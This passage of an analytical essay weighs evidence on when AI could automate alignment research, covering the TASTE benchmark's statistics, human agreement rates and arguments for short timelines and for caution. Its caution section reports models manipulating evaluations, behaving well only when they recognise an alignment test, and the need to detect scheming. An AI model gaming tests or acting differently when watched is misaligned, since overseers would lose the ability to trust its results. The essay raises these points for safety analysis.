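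With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is about 5 percentage points (√(0.25/92)), so Fable 5's score of 60 per cent is just under two standard errors above chance. A guessing model would score at least that high about one time in 26, and the best of ten models guessing independently would do so about a third of the time. Even Fable 5 may therefore have none of the skill that the test measures. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

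Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the models or rule out a modest improvement over time. Still, the near-chance scores of two leading models are the most direct evidence that general capability does not predict every research skill.

The human standard is less reliable than the 77 per cent agreement rate implies. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after pairs of researchers had talked and Baig and colleagues had kept only strongly held judgements, and to 77 per cent when they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. The benchmark therefore covers cases where researchers were unusually sure, and doesn't show that researchers can rank ordinary proposals reliably.

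*TASTE* also doesn't show whose preferences were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the model used very little text to reason and could not search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more effort. Fable 5 already did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

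Judgement of this kind matters most when experiments are expensive or their results are hard to interpret. *TastyBench* describes it as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. When a benchmark gives a quick and trustworthy score, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying several options, and Chen's agents tried about 150. When the results need interpretation, an agent that runs two proposals still has the same difficulty telling which is better.

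That difference fits what happened in interpretability. Agents were good at finding features that separated one set of texts from another, a task that can be scored immediately. They were worse at noticing that a control experiment had refuted their choice, or that a test covered only half of a hypothesis.

### The case for short timelines

Someone who expects automated alignment research by 2027 or 2028 can argue from the August experiment, without needing the interpretability series to show a clear trend. Agents can already find working fixes for known failures at a small fraction of the cost of human labour, and can nearly match a company's own alignment training on a model stronger than themselves. By December, other models had surpassed the ones those agents ran on.

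The agents' lack of judgement may matter less than it seems if researchers can turn more of the field into problems with a score. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people spend their time building benchmarks. Carlsmith adds that automated empirical researchers could work on evaluation itself, for example by testing methods of supervising AI, studying how training generalises and looking for ways to detect scheming. Better evaluation would let people trust AI with work that is harder to check. Interpretability can contribute to evaluation too, because agents that explain a model's internals could help people decide whether to trust another agent's results.

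The bottleneck formula also supports this side more than it first appears to. Suppose AI's share of the work starts at 30 per cent and rises by 10 percentage points a year, and AI does its share almost instantly. The speed-up in successive years is then 1.4, 1.7, 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. Most of the gain comes in the final year, even though AI's share grows by the same amount each year. A field that has seen only a modest speed-up may therefore be much closer to a large one than its recent pace suggests. If AI also speeds up AI development, its share of the work could grow faster too.

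Staffing limits what the field can do now. Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If that is right, agents can be valuable for some time without finding new ones.

### The case for caution

The August experiment and TASTE suggest that AI does much better at alignment research with a measurable result than at open-ended research that someone has to judge. Progress on the measurable kind may therefore be weak evidence of when AI could do the open-ended kind.

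The distinction matters especially for safety, because the failures people most need to find may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach. Some failures are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test, so agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt takes too long for any team to try 150. A model more prone to cheating than Opus 4.8 could also manipulate the evaluation.

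Existing benchmarks may lose some of their value too. In November 2026 METR described an experiment in which agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. If a model behaves well only when it recognises an alignment test, the test would reward an automated researcher for the wrong thing. Even in software, where tests are comparatively good, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in a standard benchmark.

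Alignment research can also speed up while falling behind capability research. Suppose AI could instantly do 90 per cent of the work of making models more capable but only 60 per cent of the work of making them safe. Capability research would go 10 times faster and safety research 2.5 times faster. These figures are invented, but Chen and colleagues raise the same concern, since feedback on capability is easier to get. The comparison that matters is then Amodei's race between interpretability and model intelligence, and a date for automated alignment research is of little use in judging that race without a date for automated capability research.

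The strongest argument on each side concerns open-ended work, which the interpretability series barely measures. The short-timelines case requires that researchers can turn most of that work into measurable problems, or that AI judgement improves soon after coding does. The cautious case requires that a substantial part of the work can't be made measurable and needs judgement that won't improve that soon. Neuron labels can't settle this disagreement. A better test would be whether agents can pick interpretability projects that turn out to be worth doing, and notice when their own results don't support their conclusions.

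Companies might also choose to make the dates depend on interpretability. Kaplan explains that Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone. Slow progress in interpretability would then delay more capable models, including those forecasters expect to automate alignment research. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes that companies adopt no such limits.
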